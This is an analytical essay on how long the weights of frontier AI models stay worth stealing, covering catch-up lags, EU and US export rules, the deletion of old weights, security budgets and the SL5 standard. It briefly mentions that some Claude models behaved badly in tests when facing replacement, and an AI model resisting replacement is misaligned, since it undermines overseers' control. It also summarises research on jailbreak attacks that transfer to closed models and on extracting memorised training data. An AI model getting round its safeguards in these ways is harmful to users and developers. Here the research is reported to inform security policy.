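Google DeepMind was more doubtful about its own research, reporting in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes. Then in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. The two statements are hard to reconcile. The October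 report probably deserves more weight, because it rests on a capability index that had risen steadily, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview.

Neither company's evidence comes close to showing the tripling in *AI 2027*, although OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months. The scenario's date for the theft is still two months away, and no one has publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights. *AI 2027* remains a useful forecast of how a theft might matter, but its dates aren't evidence about the present.

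A thief would also need enough chips to get the speed-up. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. A rival with 1,000 researchers who each used a stolen model that much would need $2.4 million worth of computing a day, or nearly $600 million over eight months. The real cost would be lower than the list price, but a state short of chips would have trouble matching the leader's pace even with the leader's model.

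The gain could compound if models became much better at research. A thief whom the theft puts three months ahead can build his next model sooner, and that model may speed him up further. A constant lag also becomes more serious as everybody accelerates. If two laboratories double their pace, the one that is two months behind lacks progress that would once have taken four months.

For now, the horizon for this harm is D, as it is for state rivalry. D could grow to years if a developer used its best models for research and kept them private, and it was 17 to 29 months in the earlier example of a company that doubled its pace. Theft would then be most valuable to rivals, who would have the least chance of catching up without it.

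### Whether delay is worth buying

Toner argues that keeping a model secret for a few months can be worthwhile even if everybody will soon have an equivalent, as long as people use the delay as an adaptation buffer. She opposes nonproliferation, by which she means trying to keep dangerous AI capabilities from malicious people indefinitely by controlling chips, weights and safeguards, because the cost of reaching a fixed capability keeps falling and the authorities would have to watch more and more people.

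She asks readers to imagine that building a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year. Inspectors could start with large enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to suspect anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute adds that even the real nuclear regime needed an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

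On hacking, Joshua Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* also argues that the debate should move beyond denying attackers access to frontier models. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that attackers could already download and fine-tune, so better protection of a closed developer's weights would not stop them from using it.

The case for adaptation depends on people adapting, which Bernardi and colleagues treat as something societies have to organise. Glasswing supports this view. Under Glasswing, defenders had nearly five months before a roughly comparable model was free to download. Fasano and colleagues describe that period as a head start, which it clearly was for Mozilla, but when it ended, most of the open-source findings still needed a person to check or fix them. More reviewers and paid maintainers might have reduced the danger as much as several more months of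 secrecy.

Others worry less about terrorists than about a rival state, and argue that one theft could erase years of advantage. Current lags don't support that claim for weights alone, because if rivals would match a model within 14 months anyway, stealing its weights can't save them years. The claim becomes plausible if models greatly accelerate research, or if the thief also takes the insights behind the model and can use them for several generations of models. It would also be stronger if Chinese companies started falling further behind.

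Toner's argument is compatible with this concern. She says it doesn't apply to races at the frontier, where chip export controls are more realistic than they are against a terrorist with a few processors. It also doesn't cover the risk that people lose control of AI systems, for which she has much less faith in adaptation. And she finds that many supporters of nonproliferation, if pressed, mainly want to delay open releases by a year or two, stop China from stealing American models and give defenders time. That is close to her own position, so the two sides disagree less about the newest weights than it appears in public debate. They disagree more about whether to keep restricting a capability after the first year or two.

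The table lists how long secrecy matters for each harm, counting from the month the developer finishes the model. Confidence is low where nobody has measured the relevant lag or where the answer depends on how fast AI research accelerates.

| Harm | Likely thief | What sets the horizon | Horizon | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking software whose maker fixes and ships it quickly | Criminals, state hackers | H | About 7 weeks for a flaw found at once, longer for a full search | Medium |
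| Hacking organisations that patch at the median speed | Criminals, state hackers | H or D, which are close | About 5 to 6 months | Medium |
| Hacking hospitals and other slow patchers | Criminals, state hackers | D | About 5 to 11 months | Medium |
| Biological weapons | Terrorists, or whoever supplies them | D, because defences take years | About 3 to 14 months, longer if all developers filter well | Low |
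| Rivalry between states | Intelligence agencies | D, through a state's own laboratories or a download | At most about 3 to 14 months | Medium |
| Faster AI research, at today's speed-up | States with strong laboratories | D | About 3 to 14 months | Low |
| Faster AI research, if one company doubles its pace in private | States with strong laboratories | D | About 17 to 29 months | Very low |

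## When old weights can stop being protected

Once anyone can download an equally capable model, stealing an older closed one no longer gives a thief a lead in capability. The stolen weights may still be useful, mainly because they could reveal private data the model memorised, offer clues to how the developer built it, help the thief attack the developer's newer models, or provide a dangerous skill that downloadable models still lack.

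### What a thief can still get

Private data is likely to stay valuable the longest. Language models memorise some of their training text word for word, as Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed with GPT-2 in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They picked out 1,800 outputs that looked memorised and confirmed 604 as exact copies of training text, including one with a person's name, address, email and phone number. Larger models tend to memorise more.

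Training a model to act as a chatbot can hide what it has memorised. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that ChatGPT rarely recited training text until a certain kind of prompt made it stop behaving like a chatbot. They recovered over 10,000 passages of training text for about $200. Someone who stole the weights could undo the chatbot training and search for memorised text for as long as they liked.

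Most of the memorised text that someone could extract from old weights would be public web pages. The risk is greater if the developer trained on users' conversations or a customer's internal files. If a model has memorised part of a conversation that needs to stay secret for 30 years, that part still needs to stay secret after a better open-weight model is released, because the better model doesn't contain the same conversation.

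Clues to the developer's methods go out of date sooner. A thief can work out much of the architecture from the weights, but not the training text, the training settings or the failed experiments. He could see the model's size, for example, but not how much text the developer trained it on, and Gundlach and colleagues found that a better balance between the two was a major source of past efficiency gains. Once free models have overtaken a model, its design is also less likely to be worth copying, unless it is unusually cheap to run. These clues probably stay useful for months, or a few years at most.

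Old weights can help an attacker find weaknesses in a newer model if the two are closely related. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues developed attacks on open-weight models and tried them on closed ones. The attacks got past GPT-3.5's safeguards most of the time but past Claude 2's only about 2% of the time. The researchers suggested that GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable because one of the open-weight models was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. A developer's previous model is probably even more closely related to its new one, especially if the developer made the new one by fine-tuning the old one, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. The old weights stay useful to attackers until the developer retires the last close relative, which could take a few years. The developer can shorten that time by looking for attacks on the old model and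 protecting the new one against any that also work on it.

A narrow dangerous skill is a reason to protect old weights until some downloadable model has it too. For most hacking skills, this has taken months. It could take years for a skill that open-weight developers deliberately leave out, as some try to do with biology.

### Where the rules draw the line

The EU and the US have both written rules under which a closed model no longer needs protection once a more capable open model is available.

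The EU's version is in the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025). The code is voluntary, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, and developers of general-purpose AI can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to protecting models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. They must plan for insider threats and for outside groups of about ten professionals with up to €1 million to spend on an attack.

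A model is exempt from this security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. Otherwise the developer must protect the weights, however old they are, until it publishes or securely deletes them. The exemption covers only the security commitment, so a signatory would still have to report, normally within five days, a serious breach in which somebody took an exempt model's weights.

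The American version was part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the rule, which required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The bureau would normally grant licences for 18 partner countries and refuse them for the rest of the world.

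The rule required no licence for open-weight models or, according to its introduction, for closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". The bureau reasoned that anyone with harmful plans would have "no incentive to divert" a weaker closed model when a stronger one was free. The same reasoning makes the catch-up time, D, an upper limit on the confidentiality horizon.

The legal text applied the idea less directly, in three steps:

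1. Find the most advanced open-weight model, judged by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks".
2. Estimate how much computing it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods.
3. Exempt every closed model trained with less computing than that.

The estimate was not supposed to fall as methods improved. *The Parting Blow*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that the threshold could therefore rise as developers published better models.

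The introduction and the legal text could disagree about the same model. Under the introduction's reasoning, Grok 4 should have been exempt once the open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored slightly above it on Epoch AI's general index. But Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, about 86 times as many as Kimi K2.5. If published methods could match Kimi K2.5 for roughly what it cost, Grok 4 had used far too much computing to qualify. (The answer might change if more than a tenth of Kimi K2.5's training used the outputs of one closed model, because the rule then counted that model's training as well.)

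GPT-5 shows the opposite problem. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training it took about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the rule's starting threshold. By that estimate, its weights would not have needed a licence even when it was the best model in the world.

The rule also set conditions for storing controlled weights abroad, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* reproduces. Companies had to keep the weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave. Any connection fast enough to extract the weights within six months could offer only a narrow, carefully reviewed set of functions. For a one-terabyte model, this restriction applies to connections that can send out about 5.5 gigabytes a day or more. A thief who needed slightly more than six months to extract the weights would gain nothing if D was six months, but would still have a lead of almost eight months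 if D was fourteen months.

None of this ever operated in practice. Two days before companies had to comply in May 2025, the Commerce Department began to rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). A year later, Congress's auditors at GAO found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters of controlled weights to keep checking their transactions against the rule. Commerce had formally repealed it by 2 December 2026, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026).

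| | EU Code of Practice | US AI Diffusion Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which closed models are exempt | Those inferior to at least one downloadable model | Those trained with less computing than it would take to match the best downloadable model |
| How to measure capability | Not specified in the security commitment | An average or other combination of widely used benchmarks |
| Who decides | Not specified in the security commitment | The exporter, using official guidance, or the bureau on request |
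| Status in December 2026 | In use by its signatories | Repealed and never enforced |

*The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the American control "largely symbolic" because of exemptions like these. That criticism is fair if the control was meant to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading at all. Exempting models that were no longer ahead made sense if the aim was to protect a lead, although the legal text did this badly.

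### A weaker model with one dangerous skill

Suppose a closed model completes a difficult simulated network attack in three of ten attempts. A new open-weight model is better at mathematics, writing and ordinary programming, and scores higher overall, but never completes the attack. Stealing the closed model would then give attackers a skill they couldn't get by downloading the open one.

A comparison based on aggregate benchmarks would probably still rate the closed model as weaker, because hacking is only a small part of a general score. The EU's wording is harder to apply because "inferior" could mean weaker overall or weaker in every capability that matters, and only the first reading would end the protection. The second reading fits the purpose of the commitment better, since signatories have to keep the risk from theft acceptable, and that risk depends on particular skills.

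Kimi K3.1 Pro, a downloadable model, may already be better overall than Claude Mythos Preview. In November 2026 it matched Claude Fable 5.1 on a general index, and Fable 5.1 came out months after Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview has completed AISI's Cooling Tower network, and no published result shows that a downloadable model can do the same. Until there is such a result, a higher general score is a poor reason to stop guarding Mythos Preview's weights.

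The stricter reading can also keep weights protected unnecessarily. Suppose one downloadable model matches the closed model at hacking and another matches it at biology, but neither matches it at both. A thief could download both, yet the AI Office's exemption requires "at least one model" that is better by itself. A more sensible test would check, for each dangerous skill, whether any downloadable model has it. The exception would be an attack that needs both skills in one model, which is hard to rule out but seems less common.

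### Who compares the models, and how

The developer will usually make the first judgement. Under the American rule, an exporter could classify its own model using guidance from the bureau, or technical opinions from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). It could also ask the bureau to decide. The EU's AI Office can assess whether signatories comply, but signatories have to send it six-monthly updates only on their most capable models, which are unlikely to include an old one.

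Developers know their own models best, but they save money and effort by calling a model obsolete. CAISI and AISI would be better placed to make the final comparison, since they already test open-weight models against closed ones on private tasks. They would need the old model's earlier results on the same tests, or access to the model itself.

A fair comparison should measure what an attacker could do with each model. Testers should remove both models' refusals, give them the same tools and computing time, and fine-tune the open-weight model if an attacker could afford to. Otherwise, they might underestimate the open-weight model and protect the old one for too long. If benchmark questions leaked into the open-weight model's training data, its scores can be too high, which could lead testers to stop protecting the old model too soon.

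The testers also need to run enough attempts. A model that completes an attack 10% of the time has about a 7% chance of succeeding at least three times in ten attempts, so luck could make it look equal to a model that succeeds 30% of the time. For a skill that could cause a catastrophe, it would be reasonable to require a clear match over many more attempts before ending protection.

A comparison like this one also concerns a single version of each model, according to the AI Office's glossary. If free models have overtaken a developer's ordinary customer version but not an internal version fine-tuned for hacking, the developer would still have to guard the internal version.

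### Deleting old weights or keeping them

Deletion removes all four kinds of residual value, but only if the developer finds every copy. A model that served customers may have been on machines in many data centres, some owned by cloud partners. The simplest method is to keep every stored copy encrypted and then destroy the key, which works only if nobody has saved the key or an unencrypted copy. Deletion does not affect copies that somebody has already stolen, or recorded traffic that an eavesdropper may later decrypt.

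It also doesn't delete what the developer knows about the model. Signatories of the EU's code must keep a detailed description of the architecture for at least ten years after putting a model on the market. A thief who mainly wants the design may find that description more useful than the weights.

In *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of those it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons were that some users value particular models, that researchers can still learn from old ones, that some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, and that models might have interests of their own.

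The moral reason for keeping old models is disputed, but the research reason is strong on its own. If investigators later suspect that a model helped with an attack or had a hidden flaw, they may need to run it again. Testers also need the model to compare it with free models on a new private benchmark. Deleting it permanently rules out these uses, and a developer that keeps it can still delete it later.

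Keeping weights for decades gives thieves more time to steal them. If the chance of theft is 1% a year, the chance over 30 years is about 26%. A late theft should do much less damage than an early one, though how much less depends on what the weights contain.

Suppose that the monthly chance of theft stays constant and the value of a model's capability halves every six months. Suppose also that the private data in the model is always worth 1% of the model's original value to a thief. The expected loss from theft over the first two years of storage is then the same as from storing the model at its original value for 8.4 months. The next 28 years add the equivalent of only 3.9 months, and the private data accounts for 3.4 of them. A developer that plans to keep its models for decades therefore has a good reason to keep private data out of the training text.

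The chance of theft can also fall a lot after a model retires. An archived model doesn't serve customers, so the developer can keep a few encrypted copies on disks with no network connection and split the key among several people. If this made theft ten times less likely from the third year on, those 28 years would add about 0.4 months' worth instead of 3.9. The benefit disappears if the developer puts the model back online or lets many researchers copy it.

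An archive becomes a greater risk as it grows. A company that stores two one-terabyte models a year will have 60 after 30 years, and they will fit on a few large disks. One dishonest archivist could take them all, including any that still had a rare skill or contained private data. Keeping the most sensitive models in separate places, under separate keys, would limit the loss. Anthropic's promise also leaves open who would guard the weights if the company closed or was sold.

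## What the time horizon means for security spending

A thief gains little by stealing a frontier model's weights more than about 3 to 14 months after the developer finished training it. Protection against a foreign intelligence agency takes much longer to build, because it requires designing new chips, constructing special buildings and vetting staff. If a company starts this work on the day it finishes a model, rivals will have matched the model before the work is done.

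Security work that takes years to finish can still be worthwhile, because the company will have newer models to protect by then. If it finishes a model every six months, a secure building that opens in 2029 and lasts five years will protect ten models, none of which exists yet. Each is worth stealing for only a few months, but the newest will never be more than six months old.

Thieves can spread their costs in the same way. RAND assumes that a state may spend up to $1 billion on a top-priority operation. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme reportedly cost about that much, as the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage notes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. A billion dollars would be a high price for one model that a rival could build for a few hundred million, but if the operation yields ten models in five years, the price falls to $100 million each.

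### The SL5 standard

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe what a company would need to withstand such an operation. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that includes security engineers from leading AI companies, and want those companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The first draft, from March 2026, has 43 controls in ten groups. These controls supplement NIST's general catalogue of security controls and cover only the work that has to start years ahead.

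Some of that work is construction. Rooms that hold weights would follow the rules US intelligence agencies use for rooms where people handle secrets. They have unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, almost never have windows, and are shielded so that nobody outside can pick up signals from the equipment. Engineers need to design the shielding into the building from the start.

The chips need changes too, because a chip has to decrypt the weights before computing with them. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to block the host computer from accessing their memory, run only approved code and resist physical tampering. Manufacturers have to add these features before they send a design to the factory. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's processor for some of this protection.

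Staff would fall into five levels of sensitivity, with deeper background checks at each higher level. Only people at the top level could enter the secure rooms without an escort, and only in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that a private company can vet people well enough to stop foreign spies, and they leave open whether the government would have to help.

The weights would stay in an enclave inside a network with no outside connections. Researchers couldn't write code interactively in the enclave and would have to test and sign every program before running it there. Hardware would limit how fast data can leave the enclave, to make stealing the weights "infeasible within acceptable time scales". The draft gives no figure, but the confidentiality horizon is a sensible time scale. For a one-terabyte model and a catch-up time, D, of nine months, the limit would be 3.6 gigabytes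 a day. Larger transfers between sites would have to go on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

A company couldn't sell access to a model from this network, because no part of the network is open to the public. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company that is close to automating its own AI research and gets more value from using its models than from selling them. Secrecy also lasts longest in that case. D was 17 to 29 months in the earlier example of a company that doubled its pace in private. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 buildings for running finished models, with devices that let data flow in only one direction.

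The task force wants companies to be able to switch on SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. If D is nine months and a company decides on the day it finishes a model, taking six months to switch on SL5 leaves only three months of lead to protect. To protect more of the lead, the company would need to decide while the model was still in training.

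Nobody knows what D will be in 2029, which is a good reason to make the slow preparations before deciding whether to use them. If free models still trail by a few months, a company can leave the most disruptive controls switched off. If one company is two years ahead, it will need protection that takes more than six months to build.

### How much a company should spend

In 2002 the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model of how much a company should spend on protecting information. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016) explain it in *Investing in Cybersecurity*. Let v be the chance of a breach at present and L the loss it would cause, so that the expected loss is vL. If spending z lowers the chance to S(z, v), the company's net gain is

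[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The company should stop spending on security when another dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar. Gordon and Loeb assumed that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. For two broad families of functions relating spending to the probability of a breach, they showed that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss expected without the extra spending.

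The best amount to spend on security, as a share of the expected loss, has a ceiling because a little spending removes most of the risk when security is very effective, and very ineffective security isn't worth buying at all. The share is highest somewhere in between.

The original model uses a fixed loss, L, but the loss from stolen weights shrinks as the AI model ages. Maryland Smith Research (2026) points out that a company can keep updating the inputs. Suppose that each month of lead a thief gains costs the developer $50 million, that D is nine months, and that the developer finishes a new AI model every six months. Suppose a thief also has a 2% chance each month of getting a copy of the newest one running. The newest one is three months old on average, so an average theft gives the thief a six-month lead and costs the developer $300 million. At 0.24 thefts a year, the expected loss is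 $72 million a year, and the developer should spend at most about $26 million a year on security.

If weights never lost their value, each theft would cost $450 million and the expected loss would be $108 million a year. Ageing reduces that loss by only a third, because there is always a fairly new model to steal. But if a developer made one model and then stopped, its expected loss over the model's whole life would be about $40 million and its spending ceiling about $15 million, however long it kept the weights.

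The best amount to spend can be lower than the ceiling. If each additional $10 million a year halves the chance of theft, the developer should spend about $23 million a year, which cuts the monthly chance from 2% to 0.4%. Spending another $10 million would reduce expected losses by only about $7 million.

Gordon and Loeb's model also covers a single period and treats all security as if it wore out by the end of that period. Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021) extended the model to longer-lasting equipment and skills in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*. If a company could earn 5% a year on its money elsewhere and a secure building loses 20% of its value each year, a dollar invested in the building costs 25 cents a year. Under one of the standard forms of S, the company should keep investing until the remaining expected loss is half what the one-period model would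 accept.

In the example, a $100 million building that lasts five years would be far too expensive if it protected only a single model. But over five years of new models, the expected loss is $360 million and the spending ceiling is $132 million, so the building could be worth its price if it stopped most thefts.

### Where the 37% rule fails

The rule depends on how security spending reduces risk. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed a case that satisfies the original assumptions but justifies spending up to 50% of the expected loss. He raised this to nearly 100% by dropping one mathematical condition he considered unnecessary.

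Spending on protection against states may not have diminishing returns. Cutting a network off from the outside achieves little if one forgotten cable still connects it, so the last $10 million spent might achieve far more than the first. A company that judged the project by its first results would then give up too soon.

A larger problem is that the rule counts only the company's own losses. If a thief uses the model to attack hospitals, most of the harm falls on people unconnected to the developer. Suppose that each month of a thief's lead costs the public $150 million on top of the developer's $50 million. The total expected loss is then $288 million a year, and the spending ceiling for society as a whole is $106 million, which is more than the $72 million the developer expects to lose. Krutilla and colleagues report that society's ceiling exceeds the company's expected loss whenever outside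 losses are more than 72% greater than the company's own.

If each $10 million still halves the risk, the best amount for society is $43 million a year, which is $20 million more than the developer would choose. The extra $20 million would save the developer only $11 million but everyone else $32 million. A company that considers only its own losses therefore won't spend it unless somebody pays it to, requires it to or makes it liable for the harm to others.

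Thieves also respond to security, whereas the model treats the chance of an attack as given. If two developers have equally good AI models and one improves its protection, a thief may turn to the other. The first developer is safer, but the public may be no better off. This is a reason to raise standards at all the leading companies together.

Finally, the formula needs numbers that nobody has, so it is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for setting a budget. The figures above are invented, and no one can estimate with much confidence how much a stolen model would add to the cost of terrorism or war.

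### What SL5 might cost

Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate the cost of SL5, and others' estimates are rough. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Jeffrey Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team who runs the research group Palisade, said the figure wasn't well calibrated.

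For a company that spends $10 billion a year, devoting a third to security would mean spending $3.3 billion. Under the 37% rule, that would make sense only if the expected loss were at least about $9 billion a year, or $38 billion per theft at 0.24 thefts a year. Losing a few months of its lead is unlikely to cost one company that much. The harm to the public could be that large if the theft led to a catastrophic attack or changed the outcome of a war.

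An essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, puts the cost of building full-scale SL5 data centres at tens of billions of dollars. Much of that would presumably pay for computing that companies would buy anyway. IFP doesn't give the cost of the security itself, which is the difference in cost between a secure data centre and an ordinary one.

Delaying a data centre's opening may cost more than the concrete and guards that protect it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a 100-megawatt US data centre a year late costs its owner more than $500 million over the centre's life. If the cost is proportional to the delay, three months of extra construction would cost about $125 million, almost the whole five-year ceiling in the example above. Shielding included in the original plans should therefore be much cheaper than shielding that delays the opening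 of a finished building.

Brundage thinks the main drawback of security is that it slows research. If fewer employees can use the weights or read about each other's methods, fewer people can help solve a problem. He says that a measure that slowed a company's research by half, or drove its researchers to a competitor, would be untenable.

Theft and slower research both reduce a company's lead, so the company can compare them in months. In the example, thefts give the thief an average of 1.4 months of lead a year (0.24 thefts a year, each worth six months). A company that works 12% more slowly for a year also falls 1.4 months behind where it would have been. If lead were all that mattered, even perfect security would therefore not be worth a 12% slowdown. The slowdown is arguably worse than the thefts, since it helps every rival and its effects accumulate from year to year.

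A company that privately uses its best models to speed up its research could reasonably accept security restrictions that would badly hurt an ordinary competitor. If D is 17 months, an average theft gives away 14 months, and the break-even slowdown rises to 28%.

### Which measures protect the most lead

The table ranks eight measures by how many months of lead each protects relative to its cost. It assumes that D is nine months and that the developer finishes a model every six months and releases it three months later. The ranking is a judgement, because nobody has published the cost of each measure separately.

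| Rank | Measure | Lead it could protect | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Limits on outgoing data | Up to 9 months per model | Network hardware, less room for legitimate transfers |
| 2 | Guarding unreleased models | Up to 3 months per model, more if the developer holds it longer | Fairly low, because there are no customers to serve |
| 3 | Fast detection and removal of intruders | About 18 months if the thief loses access after 3 months instead of 24 | Monitoring, and chips that stand idle during an investigation |
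| 4 | Insider controls | Up to 8 months per theft | Vetting, slower work |
| 5 | Protecting the most valuable insights | About 5 months on each model that uses a major stolen method | Slower research |
| 6 | Defences against distillation | A few weeks to 8 months | A less useful product, lost customers |
| 7 | Post-quantum encryption | Little now, up to 9 months per model if somebody breaks the old encryption | Low for the links that carry weights |
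| 8 | Guarding retired models | None | Low if they are offline |

Limits on outgoing data come first because they can work even when the developer hasn't noticed the thief. Brundage points out that almost nobody needs direct access to the weights, not even most of a company's own researchers. The company can let people query and fine-tune a model without sending them the weights.

Before release, a model has no customer traffic and the developer needs fewer copies of the weights, so the developer can set a much stricter limit at little cost. If nobody can steal the model until it goes on sale in month 3, the longest lead a thief can gain falls from nine months to six.

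Detection protects more months than any other measure in the table, but only if it works. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring methods used on ordinary office networks may not cope with the amount of data inside an AI data centre. Operators may also hesitate to shut down an infected cluster because every idle hour is expensive. A limit on outgoing data eases both problems by giving the security team much longer to find the thief and letting them investigate without stopping everything at once.

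Some insider controls are cheap, like requiring two people to approve any copy of the weights. Dividing all research into compartments is expensive. In *Security*, a talk given before the standard came out, Thiergart (2025) said it would reduce productivity too much. She also said US government clearances take too long for AI companies, which employ many foreign researchers.

Insights would rank higher if the table were based only on the size of the loss. RAND has defined five security levels for insights to match its levels for weights. But Brundage expects that protecting more than a small part of them would be too costly. A company could still restrict access to the few methods that would save a rival the most time.

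Defences against distillation are a low priority for security spending because nobody knows how many months they save, and because a company that wants paying customers has to give them useful answers. Blocking fraudulent accounts is probably worthwhile, but hiding more of each answer hurts honest customers too.

Lower-priority security measures are still worth taking. Companies need post-quantum encryption for customers' conversations anyway, and extending it to the links that carry weights costs little. Retired models also need some protection, but not the expensive defences used for the newest one.

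### The case for a national effort

IFP's essay, by a co-author of RAND's 2024 study on weights, proposes a national programme to develop the means of reaching SL5, the security level meant to withstand the strongest states. According to the essay, the market won't do this because a company bears only part of the harm from a theft, and because a company that spends heavily on security when its competitors don't will fall behind them. The US would be years away from being able to protect AI systems against those states even if its national security depended on it tomorrow.

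The programme would pay for research into more secure chips and software, and government hackers would attack AI companies' systems every quarter to find weaknesses. The programme would start with small secure data centres that run models but don't train them, then move to full-scale ones that the government would own and operate with companies. IFP argues that developing these tools doesn't slow anyone down, because the government and companies can decide later when to use them.

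Ladish also doubts that companies will reach SL5 on their own. He thinks their incentives might take them to SL3, and perhaps SL4 in some cases, because their models are valuable property, but the first company to pay for full protection would be at a disadvantage. The developer in the example would also underspend, since the best amount of security spending for society was nearly twice what it would choose.

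Neither argument shows that SL5 is worth its full cost. A government can't work out how much more companies should spend just from knowing that they spend too little, and the estimates of harm are too vague to settle the amount. The case is much stronger for the early, cheaper steps, such as research, small test sites and chip features, because several companies could use the results and these steps keep SL5 available as an option.

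### Brundage's case against despair

Brundage jokingly uses the term "security doomers" for people who think AI companies can't stop sophisticated states, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He considers this view reasonable because attackers need to succeed only once, AI systems are complicated, and employees resent even simple precautions.

Gordon and Loeb's model gives some support to pessimists about keeping states out. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou note that a company may do better to spend more on protecting information at medium risk of theft than information at high risk, if extra security barely reduces the high risk. If a determined state will get in whatever a developer does, the money would be better spent on stopping criminals.

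Brundage replies that companies can concentrate on protecting the weights of a few models rather than everything. The weights are large files that few people need to handle. He compares them with the most valuable private keys in cryptography, which companies keep in heavily guarded facilities while billions of people rely on them every day. The goal would be to make stealing a model cost much more than building an equivalent.

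That goal is harder to reach for a series of models than for one, because a thief can use the same way in repeatedly. A company that wants to meet Brundage's test therefore has to detect intruders as well as secure the stored weights.

He also wants governments and charities to share the cost. They could fund better protection inside chips and free, well-documented software that lets employees use a model without being able to copy it. Such software resembles the shared library that ranked first for cost-effectiveness in Gekker and colleagues' survey.

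### The case that weights aren't worth the money

If rivals can distil a model or download an equally good one within months, spending heavily to protect its weights looks like poor value. This argument holds for older models. It is also fairly strong for a company whose models are only two or three months ahead, because most of that lead will be gone before a typical intruder gets the stolen model running.

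Brundage answers that distilled models are often worse than the originals, and that some weights will always be worth protecting, such as those of the most expensive models or of models trained on sensitive data. In early 2025, he also expected American companies to move further ahead of DeepSeek as training became more expensive. That hasn't clearly happened, since the best open-weight model was still only about three months behind on a general index in December 2026. His point about a few exceptional models is more convincing, because private models and sudden jumps in ability can have a much longer D than average.

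Thiergart argues that security would matter even if China had caught up, because of sabotage. Two countries with equally good models would each have a reason to damage the other's, especially once AI did much of the research and losing a few weeks could be decisive. An intruder who can copy weights may also be able to alter them. Many of the SL5 controls protect against both copying and altering, so a ranking based only on months of lead undervalues them. But protecting against sabotage also requires some different spending, such as on checks of training data, and the risk of sabotage isn't a reason to keep old weights secret.

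The disagreement is partly about how far ahead the leading developer will get. If leads stay at a few months, limits on outgoing data, good detection and sensible insider controls give a developer most of the benefit. If one company gets far ahead by automating its research, SL5 becomes much easier to justify. Ordinary spending can be based on the measured lags, but slow preparations have to start before anyone knows which will happen.

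### What companies promise and what laws require

Companies' public promises have fallen well short of SL5. According to IFP, Google DeepMind planned in 2025 to apply only SL2 to models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI committed to no specific security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Bengio and colleagues found that some developers had committed to roughly SL3 by early 2026.

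In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised that a future level of security would protect weights against state-level attackers, but left the details for later. AI Lab Watch, which follows companies' safety promises, said this wasn't credible without more of a plan. It also criticised Anthropic for not requiring its existing standard to stop some insiders. An outside hacker who takes over such an employee's account gets the same access, so the exemption could also cover many outsiders.

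AI companies' actual security may be better or worse than they have promised. Ladish guessed in early 2024 that most leading companies were between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI have contributed to the SL5 standard, but Thiergart and colleagues say contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

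Official standards are still in preparation. NIST (2026) put three on the agenda of a July workshop: the SL5 controls, a RAND standard for SL3 and a CAISI framework for AI data centres.

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of models that pose a systemic risk to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the buildings and machines that hold them. The voluntary Code of Practice covers attackers with budgets of up to €1 million, about a thousandth of the budget assumed for SL5.

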